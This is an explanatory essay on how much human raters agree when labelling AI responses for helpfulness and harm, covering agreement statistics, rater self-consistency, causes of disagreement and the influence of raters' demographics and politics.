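Later projects often collected ratings on a scale and published a chance-corrected score. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models, three raters judged each helpfulness comparison on a 7-point scale. Their AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models compared. It was lowest when the two models were about equally good, such as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and highest when one was clearly better. Stiennon's raters also agreed less when the two texts were similar in quality. As models improve and their responses become harder to tell apart, agreement on helpfulness may well fall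 even if raters are just as careful.

Agreement looks far higher in Meta's safety ratings. Three raters scored responses to about 2,000 provocative prompts on a 5-point scale, where 1 or 2 meant a safety violation. AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2's own responses. These figures alone don't show that people agree much more about safety than about helpfulness.

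Some of that gap probably comes from the statistic. Llama 2 rarely broke the safety rules, so its ratings were lopsided, which raises AC1 and AC2. Meta also found lower scores for models that broke the rules often, such as Vicuna. But lopsidedness can't explain all of this drop. In the table on rare harm, AC1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.88 as the share of unsafe responses rose from 5% to 50%. For the score to fall to 0.70, raters must also have agreed less often about the worse models' responses, presumably because more of those responses were borderline. A high safety score for a well-behaved model therefore doesn't show how well the same raters would agree on difficult cases.

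Two other datasets have much lower scores. *Diverging Preferences* gives a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four raters compare each pair of responses, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, the researchers worked out preferences from the difference between a rater's two scores. They used quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the distance between ratings. If one rater slightly prefers A and another significantly prefers A, they are one step apart and their disagreement counts as 1, but raters who significantly prefer opposite responses are four steps apart and their disagreement counts as 16. Because the two datasets collected preferences in different ways, the gap between their kappas may be due as much to the method as to the raters. NVIDIA also left the HelpSteer2 items with the most disagreement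 out of its first release, and *Diverging Preferences* put them back.

The same researchers counted diverging preferences, meaning pairs on which raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. They found them in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and traced most of them to vague requests or differences in taste rather than to mistakes. This count tends to rise with the number of raters per pair. If raters picked the favoured response 84% of the time, two raters would disagree on 27% of pairs, but four would be unanimous on only about half. Strong clashes, where raters significantly preferred opposite responses, made up 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so HelpSteer2 is more divided by that measure, despite its higher kappa.

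### Experts, outside raters and models

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave 209 pairs of responses to a group of trained, highly educated staff, whom they called experts, and to a group hired from the general public. The prompts included general knowledge, tables and mathematics. Raters could judge the first response better than, worse than or equal to the second. The groups gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner, so most of the disagreement was over whether either response was better. With ties set aside, agreement rose to 77%.

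Yan and colleagues then tested AI raters, mainly GPT-4, on 85 items. The AI agreed with the experts on 64% of them and with the outside raters on 44%. The 64% isn't comparable with the outside raters' 70%, which the paper presents beside it, because Yan and colleagues deliberately picked the 85 items mainly from those on which the two human groups disagreed. Outside raters would necessarily have done badly against the experts on those items, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI was a worse rater than members of the public. The AI's figure would probably have been higher on a sample that included the easy items.

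In newer work, agreement varies widely with what raters judge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median agreement score between three experts rating empathic conversations was 0.53 for empathy, 0.49 for relevance and 0.28 for fluency. If nearly all the responses were fluent, the low fluency score could be another example of lopsided ratings lowering kappa. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.55, 0.48 and 0.48 against the experts. These scores are close to the experts' agreement with one another on empathy and relevance, and higher on fluency.

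Recent papers report both how well individuals agree with each other and how well they agree with an average. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people rate AI interpretations used in qualitative research, on criteria such as whether they preserved nuance. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items, was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single rating. The average of several people's ratings was acceptably reliable, because averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks. If one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.75.

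A claim that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other depends on how both kinds of agreement are measured. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) had participants and a model score conversations with an assistant for factual accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. AC2 ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 among the people, with a mean of 0.72, and from 0.74 to 0.85 between the model and the people, with a mean of 0.79. But the researchers compared individual participants with each other, and the model with the participants' combined score. The combined score is less noisy, so the model had an easier target. The figures support using the model as a stand-in for the group average, but they don't show that it is a better judge than a typical participant.

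Agreement figures can also determine what an assistant learns. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a project to train and test therapy chatbots. Its raters scored conversations from 0 to 6 on a standard scale of therapists' skills, and two people scored 20% of the data. The researchers then removed two skills, guiding a patient to their own discoveries and applying the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy, because agreement or correlation on them was 0.35 or lower. This made the reward easier to learn, but the reward no longer covered two skills that seem central to the therapy, just because raters found them hard to score consistently.

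### One rate, two very different datasets

Even when the comparison is sound, a single agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across items. Ouyang's training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice, a rate close to this could arise if every item had one answer that raters favoured 84% of the time. Two raters would both pick that answer with probability 0.84 × 0.84 and both reject it with probability 0.16 × 0.16, so they would agree about 73% of the time.

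Now suppose that raters are unanimous on 45% of items and that each rater's choice on the other 55% is a coin flip. Two raters would then agree on all of the clear items and about half of the others, so the agreement rate is again about 73% (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5). The two datasets would have the same agreement rate but behave very differently, as shown in the following figures, which use the more exact values of 83.6% and 45.2%. Both values give an agreement rate of 72.6%.

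| | Every item leans 84 to 16 | 45% unanimous, 55% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 73% | 73% |
| Three raters all agree | 59% | 59% |
| Four raters split two against two | 11% | 21% |
| Majority of three raters matches a fourth rater | 79% | 73% |
| Best possible accuracy in predicting one rater's choice | 84% | 73% |

Adding a third rater to each item does not help distinguish the datasets. With three people and two options, either all three pairs of raters agree or exactly one pair does, so the pairwise agreement rate determines how often all three agree. A fourth rater makes the difference detectable, because even splits are about twice as common in the dataset with coin flips.

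More ratings would help the developer with the dataset where every item leans 84 to 16, because a single rater often misses the answer most people favour. In the dataset where raters split evenly on 55% of items, more ratings on those items would only confirm that there is no favourite, and any single label for them is arbitrary. A reward model that predicts raters' choices 73% of the time can still improve a lot on the first dataset but not on the second.

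Stiennon's data can help show which is closer to the truth. The researchers agreed with a single rater 72% of the time and with the majority of three raters 77% of the time. If raters favored one response by the same margin on every item, and researchers were as reliable as raters, the second figure would be about 78%. If every item were either unanimous or a coin flip, it would stay at 72%. So on summaries, many disagreements seem to have come from raters failing to pick the response that most people would have preferred.

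The *Safe RLHF* figures suggest something similar. In the first round, the reward model for helpfulness predicted raters' rankings 78% of the time, though raters agreed with each other only 69% of the time. If every item were either unanimous or a coin flip, the model could not have exceeded the raters' agreement rate, since no model can predict a coin flip. But the test labels may have been cleaner than the ratings behind the 69%, so this is weaker evidence than Stiennon's. Neither result is much evidence about requests like the wedding jokes, where raters may hold opposing views.

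Even a perfect count of splits can't show whether raters were hesitant or firmly divided into two camps. The simplest way to find out is to show the same raters the same item again some weeks later. Hesitant raters will often change their answers, while those with firm views will mostly repeat them.

### What to publish besides the rate

The most useful addition is the number of items with each pattern of ratings. For safety labels from two raters, that means how many items both marked unsafe, how many only one did, and how many neither did. From those three numbers a reader can work out raw agreement, AC1, the share of flags that a second rater confirmed, and a close approximation to kappa. For preference comparisons, it means how many items had each split, such as four to none, three to one or two to two, in at least a subset that four or more people rated. A developer that can afford only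 one rater per item for the full dataset can still collect extra ratings for a few hundred items.

A reader also needs to know who was compared with whom and how the developer chose the raters and the items. When raters are hired for matching the researchers, their agreement is partly a result of the hiring. Stiennon's figures for researchers ranged from 65% to 80% depending on where the summaries came from, and Yan's AI figures are hard to interpret because of how the 85 items were picked. The developer should also say how it handled ties and weak preferences, since setting ties aside raised Yan's agreement by seven points without any change in the labels.

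If the developer releases individual ratings, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* urges, it should include an anonymous code for each rater and some items that the same person rated twice. Readers could then compute their preferred agreement statistic and check whether low agreement comes from a few careless raters or from groups that agree internally but disagree with each other.

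## Finding out why raters disagree

The right remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Asking the ten raters about the wedding jokes a second time would show which of them change their answers, but not why they change them, or whether those who give the same answer understood the question.

### A sorting procedure

| Cause | Test | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Attention checks, which have one obvious answer | The rater gets them wrong | Remove the rating or retrain the rater |
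| Unclear instructions | Written reasons, then clearer instructions | Raters read the question differently, and agree more once it is clearer | Rewrite the instructions and collect ratings again |
| Underspecified item | Written reasons, then a reworded item that supplies the missing detail | Raters assumed different things about the user, and agree more once they know | Add the detail, or accept both answers |
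| Unstable opinion | Repeated items, and reworded items with the same meaning | Raters contradict themselves | Collect more ratings or give these less weight |
| Stable difference of values | All of the above | Raters pass the checks, repeat their answers and give conflicting reasons | Keep the split |

The last cause, a difference in values, has no test of its own. A developer infers it by ruling out the other causes, so a weak test for any of them will make values look more important than they are.

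Attention checks are a sensible first step, because someone who isn't reading will fail the other tests too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked people how similar two responses were, included some pairs of identical responses for this purpose. Repeated items come next, ideally with the two responses swapped, which also exposes anyone who habitually picks the one on the left. Written reasons take the most time, so the developer can request them only for items on which raters still disagree.

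Suppose all ten raters pass the attention checks. When the developer asks them again two weeks later, one of the six who preferred Response A switches sides, and so does one of the four who preferred B. Another B rater explains that they thought the user meant to humiliate the friend, and would have chosen A for an affectionate speech. The two deaf raters choose B again and write that jokes about deafness are tiresome no matter who tells them. That leaves five firm votes for A, two firm votes for B, two raters who switched and one who misread the request. The developer has to question all ten raters, because questioning only the four in the minority would miss any mistakes among the other six.

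The simplest of these tests are cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, repeating 5% of them adds $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough estimate of each rater's consistency. A rater who matches their earlier answer on 15 of 20 items could have a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 90%. That is precise enough to spot a rater who answers at random, but not to rank the rest.

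### How often people contradict themselves

If ten raters judged the same item twice, and each chose A over B with probability 0.6 both times, they would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If six always chose A and four always chose B, all ten would repeat their first choice. The more often raters agree with themselves than with each other, the more of their disagreement comes from lasting differences between them.

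In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) measured how often raters disagreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. Sixteen crowdworkers judged 200 short texts, then judged them again two weeks later. The tasks included spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Raters disagreed with each other 33.3% of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.8% of the time. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the disagreement between raters would have occurred even if everyone had held the same views. For offensive language, the two rates differed by only six percentage points. The group was small and the texts had divided earlier raters, so the proportion may not hold for other data.

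Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two measures to sort items. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item should be subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. As a test, two experts labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relation to the measures. The experts' agreement with each other was also weak, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the sorting rule or the expert labels were at fault.

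People also change their minds about assistants' responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called that response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. This gives some support for dropping weak preferences, as Anthropic's researchers did, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

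The form of the question also affects the answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scoring each response separately with ranking responses against each other, and found that the two methods could contradict each other for up to 60% of the data. Some of this comes from ties, since people rated two responses as equal 40.8% of the time when scoring and 30.9% of the time when ranking.

Statistical models can also separate the causes of disagreement without a retest, if the same people rate many of the same items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, each rater's own tendencies, and patterns between particular pairs of raters. In its case study, stable tendencies and pairs who consistently agreed or clashed accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. The crowdworkers' results suggest the opposite,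 so a developer should test its own data before assuming either.

### Reasons for diverging preferences

Repeated items show whether a preference is stable but not what it is based on. *Diverging Preferences* examined the pairs on which raters disagreed, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes into ten categories. The researchers developed the categories using 100 pairs from each dataset.

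| Category | What divides the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Responses answer different valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
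| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One response helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, while errors contributed to disagreement in at most a quarter of the pairs. In one underspecified request, a user asked the assistant to pretend to be a database server. The assistant described itself as a database in one response, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited. Either response is reasonable without more detail from the user.

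Refusals matter far more to disagreement in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2. MultiPref's raters often disagreed about how a model should refuse, as well as whether it should. In one example, two models were asked why Latinos are privileged. One replied that all people can be privileged or oppressed, and the other apologised and rejected the premise. HelpSteer2 has no such pairs, which suggests that a dataset can make harm look uncontroversial simply because few of its requests provoke a refusal.

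Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The categories are therefore usable, but the researchers didn't always agree on the causes. They also judged the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters. A pair in the verbosity category might have divided raters who always want short answers from raters who always want long ones, or it might have left every rater unsure.

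Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected notes from raters for *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Where the three disagreed, the researchers attributed 37% of cases to different thresholds, such as how much harm makes a response harmful. They attributed another 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective requests, such as a request for travel tips from a user the rater knows nothing about. Only 2% were plain mistakes.

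That 2% probably understates error in ordinary data, because the three were experienced researchers who knew the dataset. In 25% of the comparisons, they preferred the response that the original rater had rejected. Some of those reversals must be mistakes by the original raters, and others differences in taste.

Yeh and colleagues also found a cause of disagreement that retesting would not remove. Their raters could answer "both are bad", an option that takes almost no effort to add, and did so for another 25% of comparisons. In one, the user asks whether to rob a neighbour late at night, and both responses help with the planning. The original raters had to choose one anyway, so the label may record a preference they didn't have.

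Written reasons can separate errors from opinions more directly. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. In a second round they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error only if the people who gave it rejected every explanation for it, so a minority label was kept if any of them still accepted an explanation. This method relies on people admitting mistakes, and someone who misunderstood the task in the same way in both rounds would approve their own error.

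### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They draw on survey research, including Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Some had no opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude, and answered to be cooperative. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out in the question, so rewording it can change their answer.

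To see how often people score similar prompts differently, they searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, the gap was that large in 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%).

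Both rates include scores that may not be inconsistent, because PRISM raters scored responses and the search matched prompts. Only 65 of the 136 pairs with conflicting scores had the same response both times. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better. An appendix reports a rate of 55% from applying the same similarity threshold to a pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, which is hard to interpret for the same reason.

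The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse. In about 106 cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher. The researchers classify these cases as consistent, but the 240 still includes them.

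The pairs of equivalent prompts are a better guide. Individual raters scored the two prompts more than 15 points apart 29% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters as a group may have disagreed, since they gave the first reactor prompt an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7. For a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were almost identical, yet 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, which looks much more like individual instability.

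The strongest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave the same response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
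| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected only conflicting scores, so the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. Their category labels are also interpretations, because nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. A slip of the mouse on "Hello" would look the same as a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and they take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful. But they had used the type of content to decide the category, so this result was close to inevitable.

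### Dropping the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a developer kept only consistent raters. For each PluriHarms rater, they divided the variation in scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation across random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person scores prompts on the same theme similarly, which the researchers treat as consistency. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's average rating was −0.65.

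The paper's main claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points, but its appendix supports smaller figures. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the halves' average ratings. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the inconsistent one would raise the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

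Even 11% is a lot of safety labels to change by choosing different raters. The share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average rating can flip a label.

The ratio compares how much each person's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary overall. This largely avoids making people look consistent just because they score everything near the top. If someone's scores all fall between 90 and 100, both kinds of variation are small and the ratio stays near 1.

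Raters who judge by topic also get better ratios than raters who judge each prompt on its details. Suppose one rater gives 100 to all five prompts about drugs and 30 to all five about privacy. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0. A second rater gives 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 in each theme, because some prompts are much worse than others. This rater's ratio is slightly above 1, which counts as no better than random, even if they would give exactly the same scores next month. Someone who gives the top score to every prompt on an alarming topic would have both a low ratio and a high average, which could explain part of the correlation. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't settle this. Until a study with repeated prompts does, a developer who filters raters by this ratio risks removing the more discriminating ones and accidentally making the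 assistant stricter.

### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that a better statistical model could account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each rater their own error rate. They reply that non-attitudes, constructed preferences and faulty measurements need different treatment, and that the errors don't cancel out because they tend towards leniency. The first point is persuasive, since no model can recover an opinion that a rater never had. The second is weaker, because a model can easily include a term for each rater's leniency.

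The equivalent prompts only partly support another objection, that inconsistencies average out over enough ratings. The averages barely moved for two of the three pairs, but the 15-point gap between the reactor prompts would persist however many people rated them.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain raters' inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear items, and they vary with wording and content. They also found that raters' backgrounds and personality measures predict almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. They answer concerns about cost by saying that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They expect human feedback to remain important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation even if developers come to rely on it less.

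They concede that nobody knows how much any of this affects finished models, and they haven't tested whether filtering or reweighting raters produces a better reward model. It may not, since removing the raters with the lowest agreement didn't help in OpenAI's summarisation project.

### Inferring a rater's policy from the ratings

Asking for reasons is slow, and people are often wrong about why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues try to work out the reasons from the ratings alone. They had GPT-4o list the safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails and condensed these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts each text contained. For each rater, they fitted a simple model that treats a text as safe unless certain concepts, or combinations of them, appear in it. Comparing two raters' models shows which rules only one of them seems to follow.

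As a check, they told GPT-4o to play two raters, "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. As expected, the rules unique to Alice all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob all concerned weapons.

Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same company, so models don't provide a neutral standard for sorting human disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data, citing earlier studies that found more disagreement among people than among models. They extrapolated this figure from models and one category of harm.

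Applying the method to people's ratings in DICES revealed two issues mentioned earlier, the misread instructions and the dispute over changing the subject. It also showed that some raters marked a response unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts had labeled these responses safe, but the instructions didn't say how to treat them.

The inferred rules are only approximate. On BeaverTails they matched a model rater's labels 71% to 83% of the time, so they got a rater wrong about as often as two raters disagreed with each other, or more often. A difference in rules is therefore best checked against the actual items. Oesterling and colleagues also point out that the method shows what people disagree about but not why. Someone who objects to follow-up questions may believe that a chatbot shouldn't prolong a harmful conversation, or may have thought the instructions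 said so, and the developer has to ask them to find out which.

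## How raters' background and politics affect harm judgements

Researchers often look for patterns in which raters give which answer, rather than asking raters for their reasons. Suppose the ten raters who judged the wedding jokes were five men and five women, and four of the men but only two of the women chose Response A. This is weak evidence of a difference between the sexes, because a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about half the time even if sex made no difference. To tell whether background matters, researchers need many raters, many items and a record of each rater's traits.

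### Separating the item, the rater and the group

The usual method is a multilevel regression, a statistical model that divides each rating into parts. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use a model of this form:

rating = overall average + group effects + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The group effects are average differences between people with different traits, such as age or politics. The rater effect is one person's tendency to rate higher or lower than their traits would suggest, and the item effect is how much higher or lower people rate an item than other items. If a man gives an item 70 out of 100, the model might split this into 50 points for the overall average, 20 for the item, −5 for his sex, 12 for his personal tendency and −7 for everything else.

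The model can separate these parts most reliably when people with different backgrounds rate the same items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found that Hindu raters in one hate speech dataset gave lower ratings to texts full of slang and misspellings. On inspection, this was an accident of which raters saw which texts, because those texts had more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

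A model without a rater effect treats fifty ratings from one person as if they came from fifty people. Maurer and colleagues showed this by rerunning an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, in which 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a 5-point scale. Without a rater effect, raters aged 25 to 29 scored comments 0.30 points lower than the comparison age group, and the chance of seeing such a gap by luck was far below one in a million. With the rater effect added, the gap was still 0.30 points, but its standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty) rose from 0.045 to 0.159 and it was no longer statistically significant. Every other significant difference by age, race, gender and education also lost significance. With 262 people spread over about ten age bands, the study was too small to show whether the groups rate alike.

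### Clear differences and weak predictions

Even a well-established difference between groups may be of little use for predicting one person's judgement. Suppose women give a set of prompts an average harm score of 56 and men give them 50, with a standard deviation of 20 within each sex. With a thousand people of each sex, chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. But a randomly chosen woman would score the prompts higher than a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time. Sex would explain about 2% of the variance in scores, and knowing a person's sex would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by about 1%.

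Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variance in ten sets of ratings could be explained by raters' recorded traits. The ratings came from tasks such as judging toxicity, politeness and irony. The traits, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits as well as demographics, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. Differences between the texts explained much more, up to about 70%. For comparison, similar information about American voters explained 72% of the variance in their choice of president in 2012. Hu and Collier suggest that voters increasingly follow their social groups, while a tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

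### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether people's beliefs explain their ratings better than their demographics do. They asked people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found social media posts. Some posts were anti-Black, such as one asking why there is no white history month, some were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and the rest contained swearing. Raters gave their own opinions, so this was descriptive labelling, but the offensiveness score averaged how offensive a post seemed to the rater and how offensive it could seem to anyone.

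Raters also answered questions on seven attitudes:

- support for free speech even when it is offensive
- belief that hate speech harms its targets
- racist beliefs, measured with an existing scale that asks, for example, whether minorities are too demanding about equal rights
- traditionalism
- language purism, the belief that there is one correct way to use English
- empathy
- altruism

In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five from each category. The second resembled an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people rating 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. To save time, the researchers asked only one question per attitude. Posts in this study could belong to more than one category, so an AAE post might also contain swearing.

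The table gives results for three of the traits. A positive number means people with more of the trait gave higher ratings, and a dash means no significant association. The first study's figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and the second's are regression coefficients, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Trait | Kind of post | Study 1: offensive | Study 1: racist | Study 2: offensive | Study 2: racist |
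|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative leaning | Anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 | – | – |
| | AAE | – | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| | Swearing | 0.17 | – | 0.13 (borderline) | 0.20 |
| Racist beliefs | Anti-Black | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| | AAE | – | 0.09 | 0.13 (borderline) | – |
| | Swearing | – | – | – | – |
| Support for offensive speech | Anti-Black | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | −0.14 (borderline) |
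| | AAE | – | – | – | 0.22 |
| | Swearing | – | – | – | – |

The best-supported finding is that, in both studies, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive. In the first study, the scale of racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variance in raters' average racism ratings of the posts (0.57² = 0.33). Demographic differences were much smaller. Women rated the anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did by about a third of a standard deviation, which is close to the gap in the invented example. Black raters found the posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings didn't differ significantly.

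Other findings are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It reports that conservative raters were less likely to find anti-Black language toxic, but only the first study found this. It also reports that people with racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic. In the first study, that correlation was 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variance. In the second, it was borderline for ratings of offensiveness and absent for ratings of racism. The evidence linking politics to ratings of AAE comes mainly from the second study, where conservatives rated the posts as more offensive and more racist. Sap and colleagues had expected white raters to find AAE more toxic than Black raters did, but the two groups didn't differ in either study.

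In the first study, judgements of swearing were most clearly associated with traditionalism (0.25), followed by conservative leaning and language purism (0.11). Support for offensive speech made no difference.

Conservative raters tended to give lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to swearing and, in the second study, to AAE. A developer who corrected each rater's scores for general leniency would miss this pattern, because whether conservative raters score higher or lower depends on the item.

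These studies can't show which attitude is responsible. Sap and colleagues tested the traits one at a time, and racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative leaning, so an apparent effect of one could be due to the other. They acknowledge that the effects may be smaller when raters follow a detailed policy.

They also tested whether Perspective API, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity, reflects these attitudes. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that the program underestimates anti-Black content much as the first group does. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it was one of 80 comparisons.

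### Harmful requests in PluriHarms

Sap's raters judged posts people wrote online, whereas Li and colleagues asked about requests to an AI assistant. For PluriHarms, they had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, and used software to choose 150 prompts on varied subjects, mostly from the middle of the range. The 100 raters, all based in the United States, each scored all 150 from 0 (the example was a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children). Because everyone rated the same prompts, differences between groups can't be due to seeing different prompts.

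The researchers recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures, including moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. They condensed the psychological measures into three factors, one of which combined empathy with open-mindedness, and then fitted separate regressions. The last column below, calculated from the share of variance explained, shows how much each set of predictors would reduce the typical error in guessing a rating, compared with always guessing the average.

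| Predictors | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% | 15% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% | 1% |
| Rater traits and combinations of them | 6.9% | 3–4% |

Raters who had experienced more toxic behaviour online or used social media more often gave higher harm scores. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower scores. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own. Some traits mattered more in combination. For example, political differences in ratings were larger among people who had experienced more toxicity online.

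Liberals were the more lenient group here, whereas in Sap's first study conservatives gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. The results are compatible because a racist post and a borderline request to a chatbot raise different political issues. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of politics on one kind of content and apply it to another.

Li and colleagues defend the 2.3% by arguing that most of the variation comes from the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. They also argue that traits matter because including them substantially improves the model's fit to the data. The first argument is sound, since prompts chosen to range from harmless to harmful were bound to account for much of the variation. A better test would be how much of the difference between raters the traits explain, but Li and colleagues don't report this.

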